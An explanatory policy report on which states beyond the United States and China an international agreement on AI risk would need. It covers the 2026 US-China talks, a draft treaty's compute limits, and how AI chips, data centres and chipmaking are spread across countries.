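# Which states must take part in international cooperation on AI risk, beyond the United States and China

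## AI risk agreements and the states they would bind

An international agreement on AI risk commits governments to limit, supervise or report on work with artificial intelligence that could do serious harm across borders. These harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, wars that automated systems start or widen, and AI that people can no longer control. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, but the worry is mainstream. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

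No treaty yet limits how capable an AI model a state may build. Researchers have written proposals, most of which begin with the United States and China, and those two states have been talking since May 2026. Which other states an agreement needs depends on what governments want it to cover.

### Three kinds of agreement

The most ambitious proposals would limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some also address future superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody can predict a model's abilities from its design, so the proposals usually restrict compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which inspectors can measure. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large training run takes more than 10^24 of them. A limit on development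 is only as effective as the controls in the least restrictive country, because a dangerous model does the same damage whether or not its developer's government signed the agreement.

Rules on military use of AI govern armed forces, not the laboratories that develop it. Most of the discussion concerns nuclear command, where the issue is whether software may have any part in a decision to launch, and autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An older agreement, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, similarly forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people. The convention had 128 member states as of 2024. As Scher and colleagues point out, the protocol's wording is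 not meant to prevent anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That gap is tolerable for lasers but more worrying for an AI system that might be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

Agreements to exchange information require the least from states. Governments warn each other when a model behaves dangerously, when one is stolen, or when criminals are using AI in an attack, and they may also compare testing methods. Two states can start without others, and both benefit immediately. Neither gives up any capability, so a warning system alone cannot prevent a dangerous model from being built.

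### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to join, but in most cases the treaty's main duties do not bind it until it ratifies, a formal act that often requires a vote in the national legislature. States legally bound by a treaty are called parties, and states that have not joined, called non-parties, owe nothing under it.

A treaty does not bind the states that ratify it until it enters into force. Its text sets the conditions for this, commonly a minimum number of ratifications and sometimes a list of states that must be among them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear arms, opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

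A treaty also needs a way to make decisions once it is in place. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so any one of them can veto it. A treaty can also give a veto only to named states, as the United Nations Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement, using inspectors, records, interviews, and their own satellites and other remote sensors. For AI, it would mostly mean finding computer chips and checking what they compute.

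Leaders can skip the treaty process and announce that they agree. This takes days rather than years, and it leaves each side free to change its mind. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far has been announced this way.

### Why the United States and China come first

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and neither could stop for long if the other continued. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year later, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

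China appears to lag the United States further in chips than in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he judged China's own chip industry to be "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending American export controls at the time, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat. Chinese companies have also rented chips in overseas data centres, so a count of chips inside China understates what its developers can use. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals the same week as Bessent's remarks. If China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models, hardware is a poor guide to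 how close a country can get to the leading models. Chip counts could therefore be misleading for third states, few of which would look threatening by that measure.

The United States and China also have influence over other states. If both backed an agreement, they could offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, or threaten them with sanctions, on a scale that no other two states could match.

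### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng took up the matter in New York on 20 September. According to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), their agenda covered trade, AI and critical minerals, which made AI one item in a larger bargain over tariffs and rare-earth magnets. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

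Xi came to Washington four days later, and the visit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in" November. The White House had said that both sides would use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The discrepancy is trivial, but a single negotiated text would have removed it.

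The larger gap concerns the channel. Neither announcement defines an incident, and in mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline can be useful without such definitions, since leaders mostly need one for events nobody planned for. But the published wording does not oblige either side to report anything.

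*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out a fuller programme on 10 November, in which he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Bessent described the understanding more specifically on television the next day: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." In the same interview he also said it covered "any military decisions", a far wider promise. This is the American account of what the leaders said to each other, and Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

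Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that day for a "peace declaration" in which the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. AI remained a matter between the United States and China.

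Washington does not seem to want a wide agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan), and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Any plan to add states to the US-China talks would have to overcome that objection. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

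By early December 2026, the two governments had the beginnings of an information exchange and a spoken understanding about military use. They had made no agreement about how powerful a model either country may train.

### The most detailed draft treaty

The MIRI draft starts with limits on training. Scher and colleagues published it on 18 November 2025 as an example text, with articles, definitions and commentary, for governments that had decided to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and to assist or at least not impede reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. Because no test can identify in advance which project would produce superintelligence, the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

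The limits depend on the size of the training run:

| Compute used to train a new model | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low enough that they would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using models trained before the agreement.

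To enforce the thresholds, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and forbid any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is based on how fast the chips can compute. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 running without a break would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Counting chips is therefore much better for enforcing the ban than for policing the monitored range beneath it, where the draft must also rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

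The thresholds would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a step its drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea". The trend also affects which states need to join, because a state with too little hardware to matter at the start of a halt might have enough a few years later.

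The draft calls all the parties together the coalition. A technical body under a Director-General would run the tracking and inspections. In an emergency, the Director-General could change thresholds alone, but only for thirty days. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could also admit more members. According to the commentary, these would probably be states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". But the drafters want changes to require the consent of as few states as possible, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. As a compromise, the Council could invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote.

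Scher and colleagues write that governments lack the political will for the plan, and that it would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They were confident that the plan would work technically for the AI of late 2025.

The drafters are firm that two states are not enough. If only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would defeat the halt, "likely in a couple of years". This is an estimate of how long a state would need to reach the capability at which the leaders stopped, and it rests on a 2025 comparison of national AI capabilities. It could be too short or too long. Followers have so far learned from the leaders' published work and bought chips from the same suppliers, and a halt would cut off much of that help, but a frontier that has stopped moving is easier to reach. A state that caught up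 would still have to build superintelligence, and the drafters admit that nobody knows how long that would take.

They expect a determined US-China coalition to bring in nearly every other state, or to hold back those that refuse, chiefly by denying them chips. This is a judgment about influence that the events of 2026 have not yet tested. Some of these states have AI developers, some make equipment that is essential for producing the chips, and others could do little except obstruct. In return for joining, any of them might ask for money, technology or a seat on the Council, which comes with a veto. Which of them does an agreement need, and how much should the United States and China be willing to offer each one?

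## Matching the list of states to the risk

A remedy for one danger from advanced AI can make another worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates several possible futures against four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the permanent entrenchment of a harmful regime. It rates a US government race to build advanced AI first and control everyone else's development as low risk for misuse, since this would limit the spread of the technology, but high risk for loss of control and war. Likewise, a group of states that can deal with one danger may be useless against another.

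A state is necessary to a given agreement if the agreement could not achieve its purpose without it. Other states may still be useful members or have a fair claim to join.

### Four kinds of contribution

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be excluded. Protection from an uncontrollable AI would be a public good for the whole world, so every state has a reason to let others provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by what they require of states. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book describes a spectrum from goods one country can supply alone to goods that need every country. Four of Barrett's classes fit the proposals for AI.

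A weakest-link good depends on whichever state contributes least. Barrett's clearest example, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is disease eradication, which one country can prevent by failing to eliminate the disease at home. A ban on superintelligence works the same way, which is why Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries".

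Not every country has to sign a ban on dangerous AI models. The global smallpox campaign, for example, could focus on some countries because rich ones had already eliminated the disease at home. Most governments today have no developer or computing cluster that could produce a dangerous model, so they would comply with a ban without changing anything, whether or not they joined it. The states that could undermine the ban are those able to build such a model, and there will be more of them if training keeps getting cheaper.

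A superintelligence ban differs from smallpox eradication in the incentives facing the last state to join. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to finish, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last state outside a superintelligence ban might instead see a chance to win because its rivals have stopped. How much this tempts its leaders depends on whether they think they could control what they built. If they expect to lose control, they gain nothing by being first, and persuading them with evidence of the danger may cost less than paying them to join.

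Mutual restraint, in Barrett's phrase, means "agreeing what states ought not to do", such as using a weapon or letting software decide on a nuclear launch. Often this is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state wants the others to hold back while it stays free to act. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which states would rather all hold back, and they race only if they believe others will. In both cases, the promises that matter come from states that have the weapon or could soon get it. Other states give up nothing by promising, so their promises reassure nobody. If even one feared rival stays out, the members may quit.

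The benefit of an aggregate-effort good depends on the total that all states contribute. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, for example, helps equally in any country. Incident reporting usually works the same way. Each additional government that reports AI-assisted cyberattacks or misbehaving models adds to what the others know, and the system still works if some governments don't report.

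A serious incident may start where only one government can see it. When SARS broke out, the Chinese authorities kept it secret, other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. International rules then required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, as Barrett writes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Reports from other countries could not make up for China's silence. Reporting the worst AI incidents would therefore behave like a weakest-link good. The states with frontier developers would have to take part, so the US-China incident channel at least starts with the right two countries.

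A single best effort needs only one supplier. Anomaly's examples are a system for deflecting an asteroid and satellite navigation. According to Barrett's chapter, the country that gains most from such a good will probably pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. Barrett thinks polio vaccines met this condition in the United States. If no country's benefit exceeds the cost but their combined benefits do, countries have to share the cost, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

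Some AI safety research fits this class, because a published method for detecting deception in a model is available to everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even rivals should share certain safety advances because these "offer minimal competitive edge", and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. An agreement on research could begin with whichever states are willing to fund it. But a technique for controlling dangerous models protects the world only if every developer of such models applies it, just as eradicating polio requires every country to take part even though one country developed the vaccines.

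### Four tests of a necessary state

Barrett's classes indicate how many states have to contribute, but not which ones. One can identify them by asking what each state could do from outside the agreement. It could build what the agreement restricts, supply the means to build it, host or shelter the builders, or block the agreement.

The most obvious test is whether a state can build advanced AI, and it should also cover states that could gain that ability while the agreement is in force. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that governance may have to apply to all countries, particularly those with frontier AI companies.

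A supplier is necessary only if buyers cannot replace it. When ten countries make a component, losing one changes little, but a sole supplier can matter more than most builders. Suppliers can also help with verification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. A chipmaking country has records of who bought the chips and can stop selling them.

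States that host foreign developers are easier to overlook. A developer that cannot train a model at home may rent a data centre abroad or move its researchers there, as Chinese companies have done with rented chips. Electricity, land and a permissive government may be enough to make a state a host, even if it has no AI industry of its own, and a criminal group needs even less from its host.

A state can legally block an agreement only if it has a veto in the forum negotiating it, or if the treaty cannot enter into force until that state ratifies it. Negotiators can sometimes avoid the problem by moving to another forum.

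What an agreement permits may affect which states would try to block it by force. Katzke and Futerman argue that China or Russia could see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a joint US-Chinese project to build superintelligence would threaten the deterrent of any nuclear-armed state left out, giving that state a motive to attack, while a general halt would not threaten any state's deterrent.

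### Which states the tests pick out

| Risk | Could build it | Supplies the means | Hosts or shelters builders | Could block an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of frontier AI | United States and China now, a few followers later | Makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | States with large data centres open to foreign developers | Any state with a veto in the chosen forum; nuclear-armed states that feel threatened |
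| Software deciding on a nuclear launch | The nine nuclear-armed states | No outside state is decisive | Hosts of an ally's weapons matter little, since the owner controls the launch | Any of the nine, by refusing to take part |
| Autonomous weapons | Large arms producers and a growing number of drone makers | Many interchangeable makers of parts | States that arm or shelter militias | Russia and the United States, judging by the talks of 2026 |
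| Misuse by non-state groups | States whose companies release very capable models | States with cloud companies or firms that make DNA to order | Almost any state | Few, since willing states can act without the rest |

The list for nuclear launch is the shortest and most certain: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Support for diplomacy at the United Nations has so far come mainly from states not on this list. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The official record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

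None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. Six opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani report in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia considered the discussion premature because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed the matter among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to command systems. A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

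Mennesson and Harjani still see some value in the resolution, because they take the opposition of four established nuclear powers as a sign that even a non-binding text can create expectations. That is plausible, though governments also vote against texts simply because they dislike the wording. The private understandings between American and Chinese leaders involve only two of the nine nuclear powers, but both have weapons to keep under human control.

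Many more actors could build autonomous weapons, and broad support has not been enough to restrict them. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts most UN members in favour of action. Yet UN talks in November 2026 produced only a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to the United States as well, and says the outcome left open whether future measures would be binding.

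Which states object also depends on a resolution's wording. In the same session that it adopted the resolution on nuclear command, the General Assembly passed a broader one on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations meeting record. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear resolution, did not vote against the broader one.

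Controlling the release of AI models that non-state groups could misuse depends on the few states whose developers can build them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and adding states to an agreement cannot reverse that. Police work against the people who would misuse such a model depends on nearly every state. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the rest. He expects them to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

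### Whether exposure to the risk earns a seat

Most African and Latin American states probably pass none of the four tests when the goal is a limit on frontier AI. But a loss of control could kill their citizens along with everyone else. The moral case for universal membership is that people should have some say over a risk that others impose on them. That case is stronger if the coalition plans to restrict what outsiders may buy or build, because such rules are hard to defend to governments that nobody consulted.

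There are also practical arguments for including more states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty-based international AI project and argues that it would give influence to states that a technology race would otherwise sideline. Developing countries struggle to restrain global technology companies on their own, and a share in the benefits would give them a reason to support the project. Including them early also saves trouble later, when cheaper training may have made some of them able to build advanced AI. But the paper concedes that fear of misuse may require more selective participation in practice, so it would let states join for the economic benefits and added safety without giving them access to the internal research.

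The usual objection to universal bodies is that they are slow. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments gave top priority to getting help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups gave it to safety. At a later expert meeting, some participants called Geneva the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance, and others found the discussion abstract.

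The dialogue will meet again in May 2027, and its mandate does not extend beyond that. The UN's scientific panel reported in July that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would increase about three- to sixfold between the dialogue's two sessions.

This is weaker evidence against universal membership than it looks, because the dialogue had no mandate to negotiate binding rules. Small groups also stall. The G7 has only seven member countries, yet its leaders' texts in June left out the group's own reporting scheme for AI developers. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others. The delay negotiators should worry about comes mainly from giving every member a veto.

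Exposure to a risk is a good reason to give a state a hearing, warnings and a share of the benefits, but not a veto, which could block protection that other exposed states need. The MIRI draft already lets its Council invite parties to debates without giving them a vote. It is uncertain whether many governments would accept those terms, and their interest in AI capacity suggests they might ask for it in return.

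### Guest lists chosen for other reasons

Governments often start with the states they usually invite. For the G7 summit in June 2026, France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into discussions that included AI supply chains and incident sharing. Of these five, only South Korea is a major producer of advanced chips. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, was not included. Leaving it out of a treaty on chips would be a mistake, though it was not necessarily one for the summit, since the G7 has many other purposes.

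A state with little standing in AI can be more useful than a prestigious one. Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States plans to test a system for recording the origin of shipments with Panama's ports and customs service. The system is meant to speed up trade in chips and other goods, but similar records could help inspectors detect smuggling.

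The other common mistake is to use one list for every risk. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, warns of autonomous weapons, AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons, wars that faulty AI could start, and superintelligence. He looks to the same middle powers for all of these, states with economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. His core group is Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries, with important roles for Australia, Canada, Japan and perhaps India.

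Britain and France are the only members of that core with nuclear weapons. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are missing altogether. So are Taiwan and South Korea, which would need to take part in a limit on chips. Capri wants the middle powers to keep trying to bring in the United States and China, but adding those two would still leave these gaps. His group is much better suited to the shared evaluation systems he also proposes, because each new member adds something and the others can start without it.

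## Finding the states that could build dangerous AI or supply the means

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so a search for states that could build one can start with where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced them through customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries.

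The 18 per cent of AI hardware outside the United States and China is still a large amount. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. If Epoch's shares hold for that total, about three million H100-equivalents are outside the two countries.

Other measures give different shares:

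| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, projected for 2030 | 73% | about 5% | about 22% |
| All computing, including ordinary data centres, 2026 | 46% | 21% | 33% |

China's share is the least certain. The 2025 cluster figures come from Epoch AI, whose data, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. The 2030 projection, from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), counts only sites its researchers could identify, which probably leaves out many in China. The 21% comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted in the state-run Global Times (Li, *China’s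 share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026). No third country ranks ahead of China on any of the AI measures. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, have only marginal shares of the AI clusters.

### The best models made elsewhere

France has the strongest model of any country other than the United States and China, Mistral Large 4. Mistral, a company in Paris, opened a preview of the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Mistral described it as well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

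Mistral was probably more than three months behind the best proprietary models, and six months to a year would be a fair guess. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. By that measure, the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was already 95 days behind when it came out, and Mistral's Large 4 scored below Moonshot's open model in October.

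The gap may be wider on tests that developers cannot prepare for. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 fell from 38 points to 25 on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Most of the new version's tests are private or have secret answers. The article is a machine-written news summary, so it is weak evidence.

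Large 4 ranked first outside the two leading countries, so the best models from everywhere else were at least as far behind on that index. This includes models from South Korea, Japan, India, Israel, Russia and the Gulf states, which all have companies or institutes that train their own. Britain is harder to place because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company and uses its parent's chips. Without Google, Britain would have many of the necessary researchers but little of the hardware.

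All these lags are between public models. Laboratories often have stronger unreleased models, so the true lag behind the frontier is probably longer.

Fear of losing access to American models is helping developers outside the United States and China. Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses worried about losing that access, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), and the company raised €3 billion in September. An agreement that cut other countries off from the leading models without offering them anything in return would give their governments another reason to pay for national models.

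### How the limit sets the list

In real training, an H100 runs at perhaps 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times larger, so it takes 100,000 chips the same 29 days.

The chip price in the MIRI draft gives a rough cost for each run. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

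| Training run | H100s needed for 29 days | Price of the chips in 2025 | Electricity | States that could do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | about $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | At least 21 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | about $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | Two for certain, perhaps a handful more |

The counts are estimates of how many states have enough chips on their territory, whoever owns them. For the smaller run, a cautious list has the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia probably belongs on it too. Most governments could easily afford $31 million, so the real number depends mostly on who is allowed to buy the chips.

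Developers in several of these countries have already gone past 10^24 FLOP. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, according to yam News' *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The run would have used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP if each chip were only as fast as an H100, and Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast. For other models, by a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of words). Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, published in 2023, on 3.5 trillion tokens using chips rented from Amazon, which works out at nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Swiss public universities reached about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025 with their model Apertus.

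Only the United States and China clearly have companies with enough chips for the larger run. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the sixty or so largest in operation or under construction in July 2026. *AI climate trajectories* projects that Britain will have 1.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, ten times what the larger run needs, and that the next seven countries will average about 800 megawatts each. By 2030, perhaps ten states could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

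A state willing to wait needs fewer chips. Ten thousand H100s would finish the larger run in about 290 days, and 4,000 would take two years. An agreement meant to last several years should therefore include states based on what they could train over that whole period.

A low limit on training compute would give a wide margin of safety but require inspections in many more countries. A limit of 10^26 operations would involve few states at first, but it would permit training close to the present frontier, which could defeat the purpose of the limit.

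### Who makes the chips

Hardly any of the 21 states could replace their chips if the suppliers stopped selling. Most of the market shares below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chokepoints, though some rest on a 2021 source. The claim that lithography has a sole supplier comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
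|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | United States (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD) | One company supplies about 86% |
| Making the processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | 92% of the most advanced production |
| Printing the finest circuit patterns | Netherlands (ASML) | One company makes all the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Three companies |
| Factory equipment in general | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Five companies have 70% |
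| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Five companies have 90% |

Each step in making an AI processor depends on the others. An American company designs the processor and sends the design to TSMC, which prints it onto wafers with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use very short-wavelength light to draw features too small for older equipment. Memory makers supply stacks of fast memory, and a packaging plant joins these to the processor. Japanese companies provide many of the wafers, tools and light-sensitive chemicals.

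Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute depends on how it is measured. Stanford HAI puts it at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The exact share matters little in deciding which states must take part, because all three companies are American.

To stop an outsider from making advanced chips, the parties need to control only one step that the outsider cannot replace. But bringing in one supplier state may not be enough, because the others could keep producing with the equipment they already have. Taiwan is the clearest example, since if the Netherlands joined and Taiwan did not, TSMC could run its existing machines for a good while and sell to anyone. Taiwan therefore has to take part in some form, whatever its diplomatic status.

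The MIRI group names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members. South Korea belongs with them because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, which brings the country closer than any other third country to producing a complete AI chip. South Korean memory is also important to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1% by 2028.

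The Netherlands could not make advanced AI chips by itself, but it could equip a country that wanted to. That country would still need years to build a factory, staff it and obtain hundreds of other tools, so Dutch membership matters more the longer an agreement is meant to last. Japan's position is similar. Its companies could slow chipmaking almost anywhere by withholding materials, but it does not yet have a factory to match TSMC's. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds that Japan takes part in many layers of the supply chain, with fewer products in each. This makes it harder to identify which Japanese product would matter most.

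Suppliers currently gain influence from the rivalry between the United States and China. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to trade their support for access to frontier AI, and to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses. It does not recommend that they build frontier models, because catching up "seems very hard". A US-China agreement would weaken the threat to sell to China, since the two largest customers would no longer be competing for supplies. Suppliers that want good terms for joining might do better to negotiate early.

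Controls on new production don't cover chips already sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most of the world's AI compute is therefore only a few years old, and each year of delay adds more hardware to track than the year before. The MIRI group expects existing chips to lose their value as they break down and become obsolete, although this would take some years.

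### Who hosts the data centres

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Some of their chips are outside the United States, and more will be. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that investors care more about how quickly they can get electricity than about energy prices or taxes. This favours governments that can connect a site to power quickly.

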